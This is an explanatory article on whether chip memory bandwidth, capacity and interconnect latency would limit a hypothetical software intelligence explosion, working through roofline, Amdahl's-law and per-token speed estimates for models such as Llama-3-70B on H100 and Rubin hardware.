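# Whether the memory wall limits a software-driven intelligence explosion

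## What an intelligence explosion in software needs from hardware

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. The idea answers an old objection to runaway AI progress, that new chips take years to design and manufacture, because better algorithms can run on existing chips. Those chips still have to run the AI systems doing the research, train their successors and carry out their experiments. Modern AI chips also do arithmetic much faster than their memory can supply data, and this widening gap is called the memory wall. How far it could hold back a software intelligence explosion depends on how much data each part of the process has to move and whether better software can reduce that amount.

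### The loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, sets out the argument in detail, starting from AI systems that can do every AI research task a remote worker at a leading company can. "Software" here means nearly everything except the chips: the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, and the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in several steps. When the AI systems find an improvement, the same chips can run more of them, or better ones, which then look for the next improvement.

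A toy model in the same work shows how this could accelerate. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes three quarters as long as the last, and the times add up to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. At that point the model's output becomes infinite, though Forethought expects physical limits to intervene in reality. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows rather than accelerates.

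The toy model represents hardware with a single number, the count of researchers that the chips can run. Real chips affect the loop in four ways. They determine how fast each copy of a model runs and how many copies can run at once, and they also train the successor models and run the experiments that test new ideas. A copy is one running instance of a model with its own context. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. Developers can use efficiency gains to run more copies or faster ones. Forethought treats months-long training runs and the fixed supply of computing power for experiments as the two main obstacles to an explosion, though it thinks both have plausible workarounds.

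All of this treats a fixed stock of hardware as a fixed amount of computing power. But a chip's performance depends on how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it reads memory, how much memory it has, and how long it takes to pass data to other chips. An algorithm that halves the arithmetic in a task may leave some of the task's demands on memory and communication unchanged.

### How a chip runs a language model

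A large language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how a TPU, Google's AI chip, uses them. The chip copies a block of weights from HBM into a small, fast memory on the processor, multiplies them with the data for the current tokens, and writes the result back to HBM. To save time, it fetches the next block while it multiplies the present one. The memory on the processor can deliver data about 22 times as fast as HBM, but it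 is far too small to hold a large model's weights. Models that span several chips must also send intermediate results over the interconnect, the links and switches between chips. On one generation of TPU, the link along each axis of the network carries about 1/25 as many bytes per second as HBM.

The model runs in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, and each new token requires a forward pass that cannot begin until the previous token exists.

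Every new token also depends on all the earlier ones, through a part of the model called attention. The simplest program would reprocess the entire text at each step. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, the computation for attention would then grow with the cube of the text's length, and the computation for the other main layers with its square. Practical systems instead store two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and reread them at each step. With this store, known as the KV cache, the computation for attention grows with the square of the length, and the rest grows in proportion to the length.

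The cache saves arithmetic but takes up memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives its size for Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Each of the model's 80 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers, for a total of 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, therefore needs 42 GB. An AI researcher that keeps a large body of code and a long train of reasoning in its context would need a cache of roughly that size.

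Operators reduce the memory reads per token during decode by grouping inputs into a batch. The chip can read each block of weights once and use it for the whole batch because all the copies share the same weights. But each copy has its own KV cache, which the chip has to read separately.

### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate which resource holds a computation back with a rule called the roofline. In the form that How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* uses, it reads:

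time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is how many a chip performs per second. Bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a memory or a link can carry. The rule takes the larger of the two times because a chip can compute and fetch data simultaneously. If it had to do one at a time, the total would be the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the larger one.

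The arithmetic intensity of a computation is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. Every chip has a threshold intensity, which is its peak FLOP/s divided by its bandwidth. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from HBM, so its threshold is about 295 operations per byte. A computation above the threshold is compute-bound, while one below it is memory-bound, which means that bandwidth limits its speed and faster arithmetic units would not help.

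Decode for a single user falls far below the threshold. Each weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is one operation per byte. An H100 running one copy for a single user would use about a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity. The intensity of the work on the weights rises in proportion to the batch size, so a batch of about 300 would bring that work to the threshold. Prefill usually reaches the threshold without batching, because a typical prompt contains hundreds of tokens that can share each weight. A larger batch does not raise the intensity of the attention step in decode, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because every added sequence has its own cache to read.

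Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* considers a 70-billion-weight model running on two H100s, with one byte per weight. Sixty-four users each submit a 1,024-token prompt and receive an answer of the same length. Prefill takes at least 37 milliseconds per prompt, or 2.3 seconds for all 64. Writing the answers takes at least 13 seconds, even though each read of the weights serves all 64 users. These times assume the hardware reaches its theoretical performance. Finn found that most measured systems reach between 20 and 50 percent of it, so such estimates are more useful for ruling out speeds than for predicting them.

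The difference between prefill and decode matters for the loop because a language model does most of its thinking in decode. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that reasoning models write long sequences of intermediate "thoughts" before they answer, which strains memory and increases latency. Training resembles prefill because the chip processes many tokens in parallel. The memory wall should therefore limit AI systems doing research more than it limits the training of their successors, at least within a single chip.

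### Bandwidth, capacity and latency

Shortages of memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect speed have different remedies, though people often describe them as a single limit, the memory wall.

A shortage of memory bandwidth leaves arithmetic units idle, but adding chips can make up for it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the shortest possible time per token for one user as the size of the weights plus the KV cache, divided by peak bandwidth. An example model in *How To Scale Your Model* has 200 billion weights of two bytes each, or 400 GB. A single TPU of the kind used there would need about a third of a second to read all the weights, if it could hold them. Thirty-two of them, each reading its own share, need about 10 milliseconds. A company with money can buy the extra chips, but in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed by definition,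 so the chips to speed up one copy of a model have to come from other copies, from training or from experiments.

Capacity, the number of bytes that a chip's memory can hold, determines whether a model can run at all. The weights of Llama-3-70B take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so the model needs at least two chips just to hold its weights. Capacity also limits batch size, which can leave arithmetic units idle. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of LLaMA 2-13B, an older model, on eight TPUs with 128 GB between them. Full use of the arithmetic units on the weights would require a batch of 240. With texts of 8,192 tokens, the weights and caches for that batch would fill more than 1,600 GB, and memory runs out at a batch of about 16.

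Latency is the fixed delay in completing any transfer or operation, however small. Adding components multiplies bandwidth but does not reduce latency, and a larger machine may make latency worse by putting more distance between its parts. *Latency Lags Bandwith* (Patterson, 2004) quotes an old networking adage that "bandwidth problems can be cured with money." Latency problems are harder to fix because the speed of light sets a minimum delay. A signal to a computer 300 metres away takes at least a microsecond, whatever the cable's bandwidth. Patterson compared processors, memory, networks and disks over two decades and found that in the time bandwidth took to double, latency improved by a factor of 1.4 at most.

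These delays accumulate during decode, since every token has to wait for the one before. The chips that share a model exchange many small messages at each step, and Ma and Patterson argue that latency matters more than bandwidth for messages of that size. Splitting a model over more chips therefore speeds up a copy only to a point, beyond which the time goes to passing messages.

### When only part of the work gets faster

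The effect of speeding up one part of a job and leaving another alone follows from Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is the factor by which that share gets faster. If the improvement affects half of the original time, the whole can never run more than twice as fast, however large s becomes. The law is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued against high hopes for machines with many processors in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40 percent of the instructions in programs of the time had to run one after another because they handled data management housekeeping. He thought that programmers might halve that share but would hardly cut it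 to a third, and concluded that parallel machines would be five to seven times faster at best.

The same law applies to a research cycle. Suppose a fifth of the time is spent moving data and the rest doing arithmetic, with no overlap. Algorithms that cut the arithmetic a hundredfold without changing the data movement would make the cycle 4.8 times as fast, and data movement would then take up 96 percent of the remaining time. Further cuts in arithmetic could never make the cycle five times as fast. But the law assumes that the time spent moving data stays fixed, and AI researchers waiting on memory would have good reason to look for algorithms that move less data.

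The outcome therefore depends largely on whether data movement slows every round of the loop by the same factor, slows each round more than the last, or stops the loop from accelerating. In Forethought's explosive example, a burden that made every doubling take three times as long would stretch eight months to 24, and progress would still accelerate. If the burden grew by more than a third with each doubling, every doubling would take longer than the last, and the explosion would fizzle out. A step with a fixed minimum duration, such as a training run that no algorithm could shorten, would end the acceleration once the doublings had shrunk to that length, though steady progress could continue.

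## Why chips compute faster than they can fetch data

### From a forecast to a trend

Computer scientists complained about slow memory long before language models existed. In 1977 John Backus called the channel between processor and memory the "von Neumann bottleneck", because all instructions and data have to pass through it. Caches eased the problem (Kruger, 2008) by keeping data the program is likely to need again in a small, fast memory near the processor.

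The phrase "memory wall" spread after Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, estimated when caches would stop being enough. They started from a formula for the average time to fetch a piece of data:

average time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × main memory time

Wulf and McKee assumed a cache that answers 99 percent of requests in one clock cycle, the basic time step of a processor. Fetching from main memory took about four cycles. Main memory is made of DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, which was getting 7 percent faster each year while processors were getting 80 percent faster. At those rates, a fetch from main memory would take more than 700 cycles by 2005. Even with only 1 percent of requests going there, the average request would take 8.25 cycles in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. At least one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average passes five cycles, a faster processor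 no longer makes the program finish sooner.

Wulf and McKee wrote that their forecast was "probably wrong too", since earlier predictions that computers would stop getting faster had all failed because of some unstated assumption. Ertl, in *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, argues that the faulty assumption was the fixed miss rate of 1 percent. A program that works on the same data for an hour has to fetch that data only once, however many instructions it executes, so its miss rate falls the longer it runs. Ertl agrees that the gap between processor and memory speeds was widening and would limit some programs, but he expected others to keep speeding up with the processor.

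Language models in decode are among the programs slowed by cache misses. They reuse the same weights for each token, but the cache cannot hold them all, so the miss rate stays high however long the model runs.

Gholami, Yao and colleagues applied the argument to AI in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), using two decades of data on server hardware. Peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years, DRAM bandwidth by 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4. Over 20 years, these rates compound to factors of about 60,000, 100 and 30. In the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, a processor could therefore do about 600 times as many operations at the end of the period as at the start. For a byte from another chip, the factor is about 2,000.

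BERT-Base and GPT-2 are older language models of similar size that need about the same amount of arithmetic for a text of a given length. BERT-Base processes the whole text at once, while GPT-2 writes it token by token. In a test on an Intel server processor, GPT-2 took much longer because it moved orders of magnitude more data. The test ran one text at a time (a batch size of one), which is the least favourable case for GPT-2.

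The gap looks smaller in the figures that Ma and Patterson give for NVIDIA's GPUs, the company's main line of AI chips. From 2012 to 2022, the GPUs' arithmetic speed on 64-bit numbers grew 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, so the ratio between them grew nearly fivefold. At the rates Gholami and colleagues give, it would have grown 23-fold. Part of the difference probably comes from the length of the numbers. AI does not need 64-bit precision, and chipmakers have achieved much of their speedup by building units for shorter numbers. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in computing capability. The same switch only doubled how many numbers the memory could deliver per second, because a 16-bit number takes up half as many bytes.

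Memory capacity has also fallen behind arithmetic speed. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a design study from Microsoft Research, calculates that arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold between NVIDIA's V100, released in 2017, and its GB200, released in 2024. Meanwhile, the arithmetic a model does per token, relative to the memory it occupies, fell by about a factor of ten from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 leaves up to 95 percent of its weights idle for any given token, though all of them have to stay in memory.

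### Why memory lags

Chips compute faster than they can fetch data partly because arithmetic units fill the area of a chip, while the wires to memory and to other chips leave through its edge. Li and colleagues point out that a chip with X times the area has only √X times the perimeter. Doubling each side of a square chip, for example, gives four times the room for arithmetic but only twice the edge. Smaller transistors have a similar effect because they fit more arithmetic inside the same perimeter.

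Designers can get round this by packing more connections into each millimetre of edge, or by building a processor from several pieces of silicon, each with its own edge. Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU, has two pieces, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*. But some of the edge then has to carry data between the pieces. The processor and its memory also sit side by side on a silicon base that carries the wires between them, and Li and colleagues warn that these bases are already close to the largest size manufacturers can make.

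HBM packs its connections densely. Each stack of DRAM chips has more than a thousand data connections to the processor, and its bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each. Ma and Patterson list six generations:

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Largest stack (GiB, about 1.07 GB each) | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | none |
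| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | Rubin |

Bandwidth per stack grew 16-fold in 13 years, or about 1.5 times every two years, close to the long-run rate for DRAM that Gholami and colleagues found. Bandwidth per GPU grew faster, partly because NVIDIA went from four stacks on the V100 to five on the H100 and eight on Rubin. The latest gain per stack came from doubling the connections from 1,024 to 2,048, while the top speed that Ma and Patterson list for each connection fell slightly.

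Energy is another constraint. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that fetching 64 bits from off-chip DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), or 20 to 40 picojoules per bit, while a floating-point operation on the chip takes only a few picojoules. These figures are for 45-nanometre circuits, a generation more than fifteen years old, and HBM uses much less energy per bit because its wires are short. Ma and Patterson give a rough figure of 40 watts for an HBM4 stack delivering 1,638 GB/s, which works out at about 3 picojoules per bit. Fetching one 16-bit weight then takes about 49 picojoules, still at least ten times as much as a floating-point operation.

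At that rate, Rubin's memory would draw about 470 watts when running at its full 19.2 TB/s. NVIDIA estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of these GPUs, which leaves 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. The memory would use nearly a fifth of that. Doubling the bandwidth without reducing the energy per bit would add about another 470 watts to a package that already has to get rid of more than a kilowatt of heat.

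DRAM itself is also improving more slowly than it used to. In earlier decades, the capacity of a single DRAM chip quadrupled every three to six years. Ma and Patterson expect the quadrupling that began with the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 to take more than ten. Manufacturers have partly compensated by stacking more chips, up to 16 in HBM4, but taller stacks are harder to make and package. From 2023 to 2025, the price of HBM rose by a factor of 1.35, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Over roughly the same period, ordinary DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 times its former price per gigabyte and 0.45 times per unit of bandwidth. All memory became more expensive in the shortage of 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long run.

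HBM does little to reduce latency, which has long improved more slowly than bandwidth. A stack of HBM4 has 32 times the bandwidth of a module of ordinary DDR5 memory, but Ma and Patterson estimate that both take between 10 and 100 nanoseconds to respond to a request. In 100 nanoseconds, an H100 could perform about 200 million 8-bit operations. To use its full memory bandwidth despite that delay, it must always have requests for about 335,000 bytes in progress. This is fairly easy within one chip when running a language model, because the order in which the weights are needed is known well in advance.

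### The balance point of current chips

A chip's balance point, the threshold in the roofline rule, measures the gap between how fast it computes and how fast it fetches data. An H100 performs nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and reads 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so its balance point is about 600 operations per byte, twice the figure for 16-bit numbers.

Rubin is the newest accelerator in full production with published specifications. NVIDIA lists its speed as 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers, and its memory bandwidth as 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second.

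| | H100 | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8 times |
| 16-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 0.99 | 4 | 4 times |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7 times |
| Threshold, 8-bit (operations per byte) | about 600 | about 910 | up by half |
| Threshold, 16-bit (operations per byte) | about 295 | about 210 | down by 30 percent |

The gap therefore widened for 8-bit numbers and narrowed for 16-bit ones. The 8-bit comparison matters more for running language models, since developers can usually store a trained model's weights in 8 bits or fewer with little loss of quality. Rubin also has 4-bit units, which perform 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the mode NVIDIA lists for training. That raises the threshold to about 1,800 operations per byte, but each byte then holds two weights instead of one.

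Batch size allows a fairer comparison between formats. An H100 needs a batch of about 300 to reach its threshold with either 8-bit or 16-bit weights, while Rubin needs about 460 with either 4-bit or 8-bit weights. An operator who moves from an H100 to a Rubin and keeps the batch at 300 leaves about a third of the new chip's arithmetic capacity idle, even before counting the KV caches.

Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 2.4 every two years, faster than the long-run trend of 1.6, while 8-bit arithmetic roughly tripled every two years, in line with the trend Gholami and colleagues found. Both figures benefit from Rubin's second piece of silicon, which adds arithmetic units and more edge for connecting memory. A workload that depends entirely on bandwidth would run up to 5.7 times as fast on a Rubin as on an H100. Because of the memory wall, such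 workloads have gained less than others from each new generation.

The links between chips have fallen further behind. An H100 can exchange 900 GB/s with its neighbours and a Rubin 3,000 GB/s. The number of 8-bit operations a chip can do in the time it takes to exchange one byte rose from about 2,200 to 5,800, and even the number of 16-bit operations rose by about a fifth. Li and colleagues found a similar trend from NVIDIA's A100 to its GB300, with arithmetic speed per unit of link bandwidth rising about 2.5 times.

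### A ratio that designers choose

Physics makes bandwidth hard to increase, but designers choose how many arithmetic units to put on a chip. Gholami and colleagues argue that designers could give up some peak arithmetic speed for a better balance with memory bandwidth. Ordinary server processors devote more of their area to caches and outperform GPUs on tasks that depend on bandwidth, though their peak arithmetic speed is about a tenth as high. Gholami and colleagues suggest a chip between the two, with better caches and more DRAM. A few companies have gone further by designing chips that keep the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself.

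NVIDIA has already shifted the ratio within a single design. Its H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but a higher memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, which lowers the 8-bit threshold from about 600 to about 410. Rubin's specifications also changed repeatedly before it shipped. In the early plan TweakTown described, Rubin had 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a peak of 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second. By January 2026 NVIDIA had raised the bandwidth to about 22 TB/s, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* attributed to competition from an AMD chip. The peak 4-bit rate in the final specifications is the same as in the early plan, so the extra bandwidth lowered the threshold.

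NVIDIA could not keep all of the increase, however. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reports in *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (2026) that the company cut the official bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and the speed of the links from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, but left the arithmetic figures unchanged. A smaller system with eight GPUs lost 26 percent of its memory bandwidth. Rubin's threshold is still about a third lower than in the early plan, but the cuts suggest that even the richest chip company cannot freely choose its memory bandwidth.

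Chipmakers have had good reasons to favour arithmetic, since training and prefill can use it and it costs less to add than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson observed at the start of 2026 that no company had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models. Chips for that purpose had usually been smaller versions of training chips. If AI systems doing research came to use most of the world's computing power, and most of their work were decode, chipmakers would have a strong incentive to provide more bandwidth relative to arithmetic.

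But that would help only new chips. Nobody can add bandwidth to the installed chips during a software intelligence explosion, though the gap between computing speed and bandwidth also stops widening. The hardware by itself would therefore slow every round of the loop by about the same factor. The slowdown would grow from round to round only if new software reduced arithmetic faster than it reduced data movement. Mixture-of-experts models have already done this to some extent.

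## How fast one AI copy can think

An AI researcher working on a hard problem may write 50,000 tokens of reasoning before deciding what to try. It has to write them in order because each token depends on the ones before it. This takes about 14 minutes at 60 tokens per second and about 17 seconds at 3,000. Running a thousand copies allows a thousand lines of thought to be explored at once, but it doesn't make any one copy finish sooner.

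Some steps within each forward pass must also run in order. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by several weight matrices, and some of these multiplications need the results of others. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, counts four sequential multiplications per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 in a row to produce one token. The processor's on-chip memory is too small to keep all the layers' weights between tokens, so the chip rereads every active weight from HBM for each token. An H100 with enough memory to hold Llama-3-70B would take 42 milliseconds to read the model's 140 GB of weights, which would limit it to 24 tokens per second.

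Chips running a single copy of a mixture-of-experts model have less to read, because they need only the experts that the current token uses. The saving shrinks when several copies share the chips, because different copies need different experts. If each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts and the batch holds b tokens, Erdil expects the chips to read a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of the experts. With one expert in 32 active per token, that is about 3 percent for a single copy, 64 percent for a batch of 32, and 96 percent for a batch of 100. Each copy therefore runs fastest when very few copies share the chips.

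### Splitting one forward pass across many chips

Several chips can divide the reading between them. In 2022, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated how fast a forward pass could be if the operator could use any number of GPUs. Erdil's study responds to that calculation.

Steinhardt cut each weight matrix into square blocks of m × m numbers and gave each GPU one block. For a batch of b tokens, a GPU then performs 2m²b operations. At two bytes per number, it reads 2m² bytes of weights, and it reads and writes another 4mb bytes of inputs and outputs. If C is the GPU's peak FLOP/s and M its memory bandwidth, the arithmetic units stay busy only when the memory traffic takes no longer than the arithmetic:

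(2m² + 4mb) ÷ M ≤ 2m²b ÷ C

This simplifies to 1/b + 2/m ≤ M/C, so neither the block nor the batch can be too small. The fastest arrangement that meets the condition has m = b = 3C/M. Substituting this into the arithmetic time, 2m²b ÷ C, gives:

time per multiplication = 54 × C² ÷ M³

Faster arithmetic makes the pass slower if the operator keeps the GPU busy. A GPU with twice the FLOP/s and the same bandwidth needs blocks and batches twice as large to stay busy. It then has eight times as many operations to do at only twice the speed, so the pass takes four times as long. The operator can avoid this by leaving some arithmetic units idle, but as the memory wall grows, more and more of them must be idle for the AI to think fast.

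For an A100, the NVIDIA GPU before the H100, the formula gives about 0.7 microseconds per multiplication. The network between machines could raise that to 1.2 microseconds. Steinhardt allowed for GPUs reaching only 30 to 50 percent of their peak and for about 1.5 microseconds of latency, which brought the estimate to 4 or 5 microseconds. By his count, Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion weights, needs 160 multiplications in a row, so its forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. A person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word, roughly 350 times as long.

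The formula does not include the model's width, because a wider matrix only increases the number of GPUs needed. Steinhardt's arrangement would have needed between 512 and 2,048 GPUs for large models of the time.

An operator could go faster still by leaving more of each GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. Suppose it makes the blocks and the batch k times smaller. Each GPU then has k³ times fewer operations to do and runs at 1/k of its former utilisation, so it finishes k² times sooner. Half the utilisation gives four times the speed, and a tenth gives a hundred times. But the operator needs k² times as many GPUs to serve a batch k times smaller, so each token costs k times as much.

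Steinhardt recognised that latency would eventually end this trade but left latency out of the formula. The trade ends quite soon, because at a tenth of full utilisation the arithmetic for one multiplication would take under 0.01 microseconds, while the latency would still be 1 to 2 microseconds. At 1.5 microseconds for each of 160 multiplications, the pass would take at least 0.24 milliseconds, which limits speed to about 4,200 tokens per second.

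### When latency takes over

If companies could quadruple a model's speed by doubling the cost per token, some customers would surely pay several times that cost. Erdil concluded that latency kept companies from offering such speeds.

After each multiplication, the GPUs that share a matrix have to add up their partial results, a step called an all-reduce. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's work, gives a base latency of 30 microseconds for this step in one common setting of NVIDIA's communication software, on a machine with eight H100s. Link bandwidth matters more than this latency only for messages above about 10 MB, far larger than those that fast decoding produces.

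The simplest version of Erdil's model assumes that a message takes one microsecond to pass from one GPU to the next. With N GPUs in a square grid, each exchange involves a row of √N of them and travels along the row twice, first to add up the results and then to distribute the total. Four exchanges per layer give:

time per token = 8 microseconds × layers × (√N − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (N × bandwidth)

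The first term grows with the number of GPUs and the second shrinks. For Llama-3-70B on H100s, the formula works out as follows:

| GPUs | Passing messages (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | 0 | 42 | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 162 |

One copy thinks fastest on 26 GPUs. Beyond that, each additional GPU adds more time passing messages than it saves reading from memory, so the copy slows down regardless of budget. With 26, the GPUs already spend about three fifths of the time passing messages.

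For large models, the shortest possible time per token is approximately:

3 × (layers × 4 × delay per hop)^(2/3) × (bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth)^(1/3)

Speed therefore rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth only doubles the speed. The best arrangement then uses a quarter as many GPUs. Each GPU has four times as many weights to read but reads them eight times as fast, so reading takes half as long. The grid's rows are also half as long, which roughly halves the time for messages. Cutting the delay per hop to an eighth would instead make the copy four times as fast.

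By this rule, a single copy would run about 1.8 times as fast on Rubin as on the H100 if latency stayed the same, because Rubin has 5.7 times the memory bandwidth. Erdil found support for the rule in Groq's chips, which had up to 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest one on NVIDIA hardware.

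Larger models are slower, but the slowdown is less than proportional to their size. Designers usually add layers as they add weights, with the number of layers growing roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights. The formula then makes speed inversely proportional to the square root of model size. Google engineers measured best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Starting from the smallest version's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil warns against making too much of the agreement, since the simple formula leaves out several effects that seem to cancel out.

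The full version of the model includes more of these effects. It adds 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange, the figure for the fastest setting of NVIDIA's software, and another 4 to start each multiplication. Over the 320 steps of Llama-3-70B, these fixed delays total 3.5 milliseconds. The model's highest predicted speeds on H100s are 189 tokens per second for Llama-3-70B, 215 for DeepSeek-V3 and 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. These speeds already include the gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.

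Steinhardt's estimate of 0.7 milliseconds per token for a model with 70 billion weights looks optimistic next to Erdil's 4.3 milliseconds for the same size on newer GPUs. They agree about memory and arithmetic, but Steinhardt counted half as many steps and allowed 1.5 microseconds of delay for each, while Erdil's simple model has about 8 microseconds per step on 26 GPUs. So the speed of a copy depends heavily on how much of that delay engineers can remove.

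### How fast the hardware could go

In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA Research (2025) estimated what would be possible if engineers removed most of the delay in exchanges between chips. Their model, LIMINAL, takes the larger of the arithmetic time and the memory time, as the roofline rule does, and adds the delay for three exchanges per layer. They assumed that each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part. That is a small fraction of the delay Erdil found in NVIDIA's own software, though specialised machines have achieved delays this short.

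LIMINAL gives 2,100 tokens per second for Llama-3-70B and 776 for Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips, each reading 4 TB/s from HBM. These speeds are for a single user with 4,000 tokens of context. Extending the context to 128,000 tokens lowers them only to 1,900 and 743, because one copy's KV cache is small compared with the weights. Long contexts mainly reduce the number of copies that can share the chips.

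Faster memory raises the maximum speed, but only up to a point. Stacking DRAM directly on the processor or keeping the weights in SRAM would allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second on the models in the study, even with 128,000 tokens of context. Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware can "easily" exceed 2,000 tokens per second, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

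Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers and so needs 378 exchanges per token, three per layer. At 1.5 microseconds each, the exchanges take 0.57 milliseconds, which would hold the model below 1,800 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory. To reach 10,000 tokens per second, the whole forward pass would have to finish in 100 microseconds. Each exchange could then take only about a quarter of a microsecond, even if reading the weights took no time.

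Newer models have higher ceilings because fewer of their weights are active. *Serving Intelligence*, a later talk on LIMINAL by Sankaralingam, one of its designers, gives 2,400 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 on 128 GPUs, 2,600 for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, and 5,000 for GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model from OpenAI. The 2025 study had put DeepSeek-V3 at only about 660, which is roughly what LIMINAL gives if the chips read all the model's weights for every token. The 2,400 figure is roughly what it gives if they read only the active ones. Sankaralingam looks to new algorithms, and hardware flexible enough to run them, to reach 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per second.

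LIMINAL's speeds are upper limits, since it ignores software overhead and assumes that chips always fetch data before they need it. Still, its figure for Llama 3.1 405B is more than six times Erdil's, mostly because its delays are shorter. Some delays come from communication software and from the way programs start each step, which AI systems could improve on chips that are already installed. Others come from the wiring, which software can't change. H100s have fast connections only within a machine of eight, so a group of 128 would have to send many of its messages over a slower network.

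### Speeds in 2026

The models people use for everyday work run far below these ceilings. According to NVIDIA, the most popular tools for AI agents run at about 60 tokens per second. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this is already about eleven times as fast as a person reads.

The fast mode of Anthropic's newest models writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). If latency didn't matter, Steinhardt's rule would give four times the speed for twice the cost. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but a smaller speedup is what one would expect if latency does matter.

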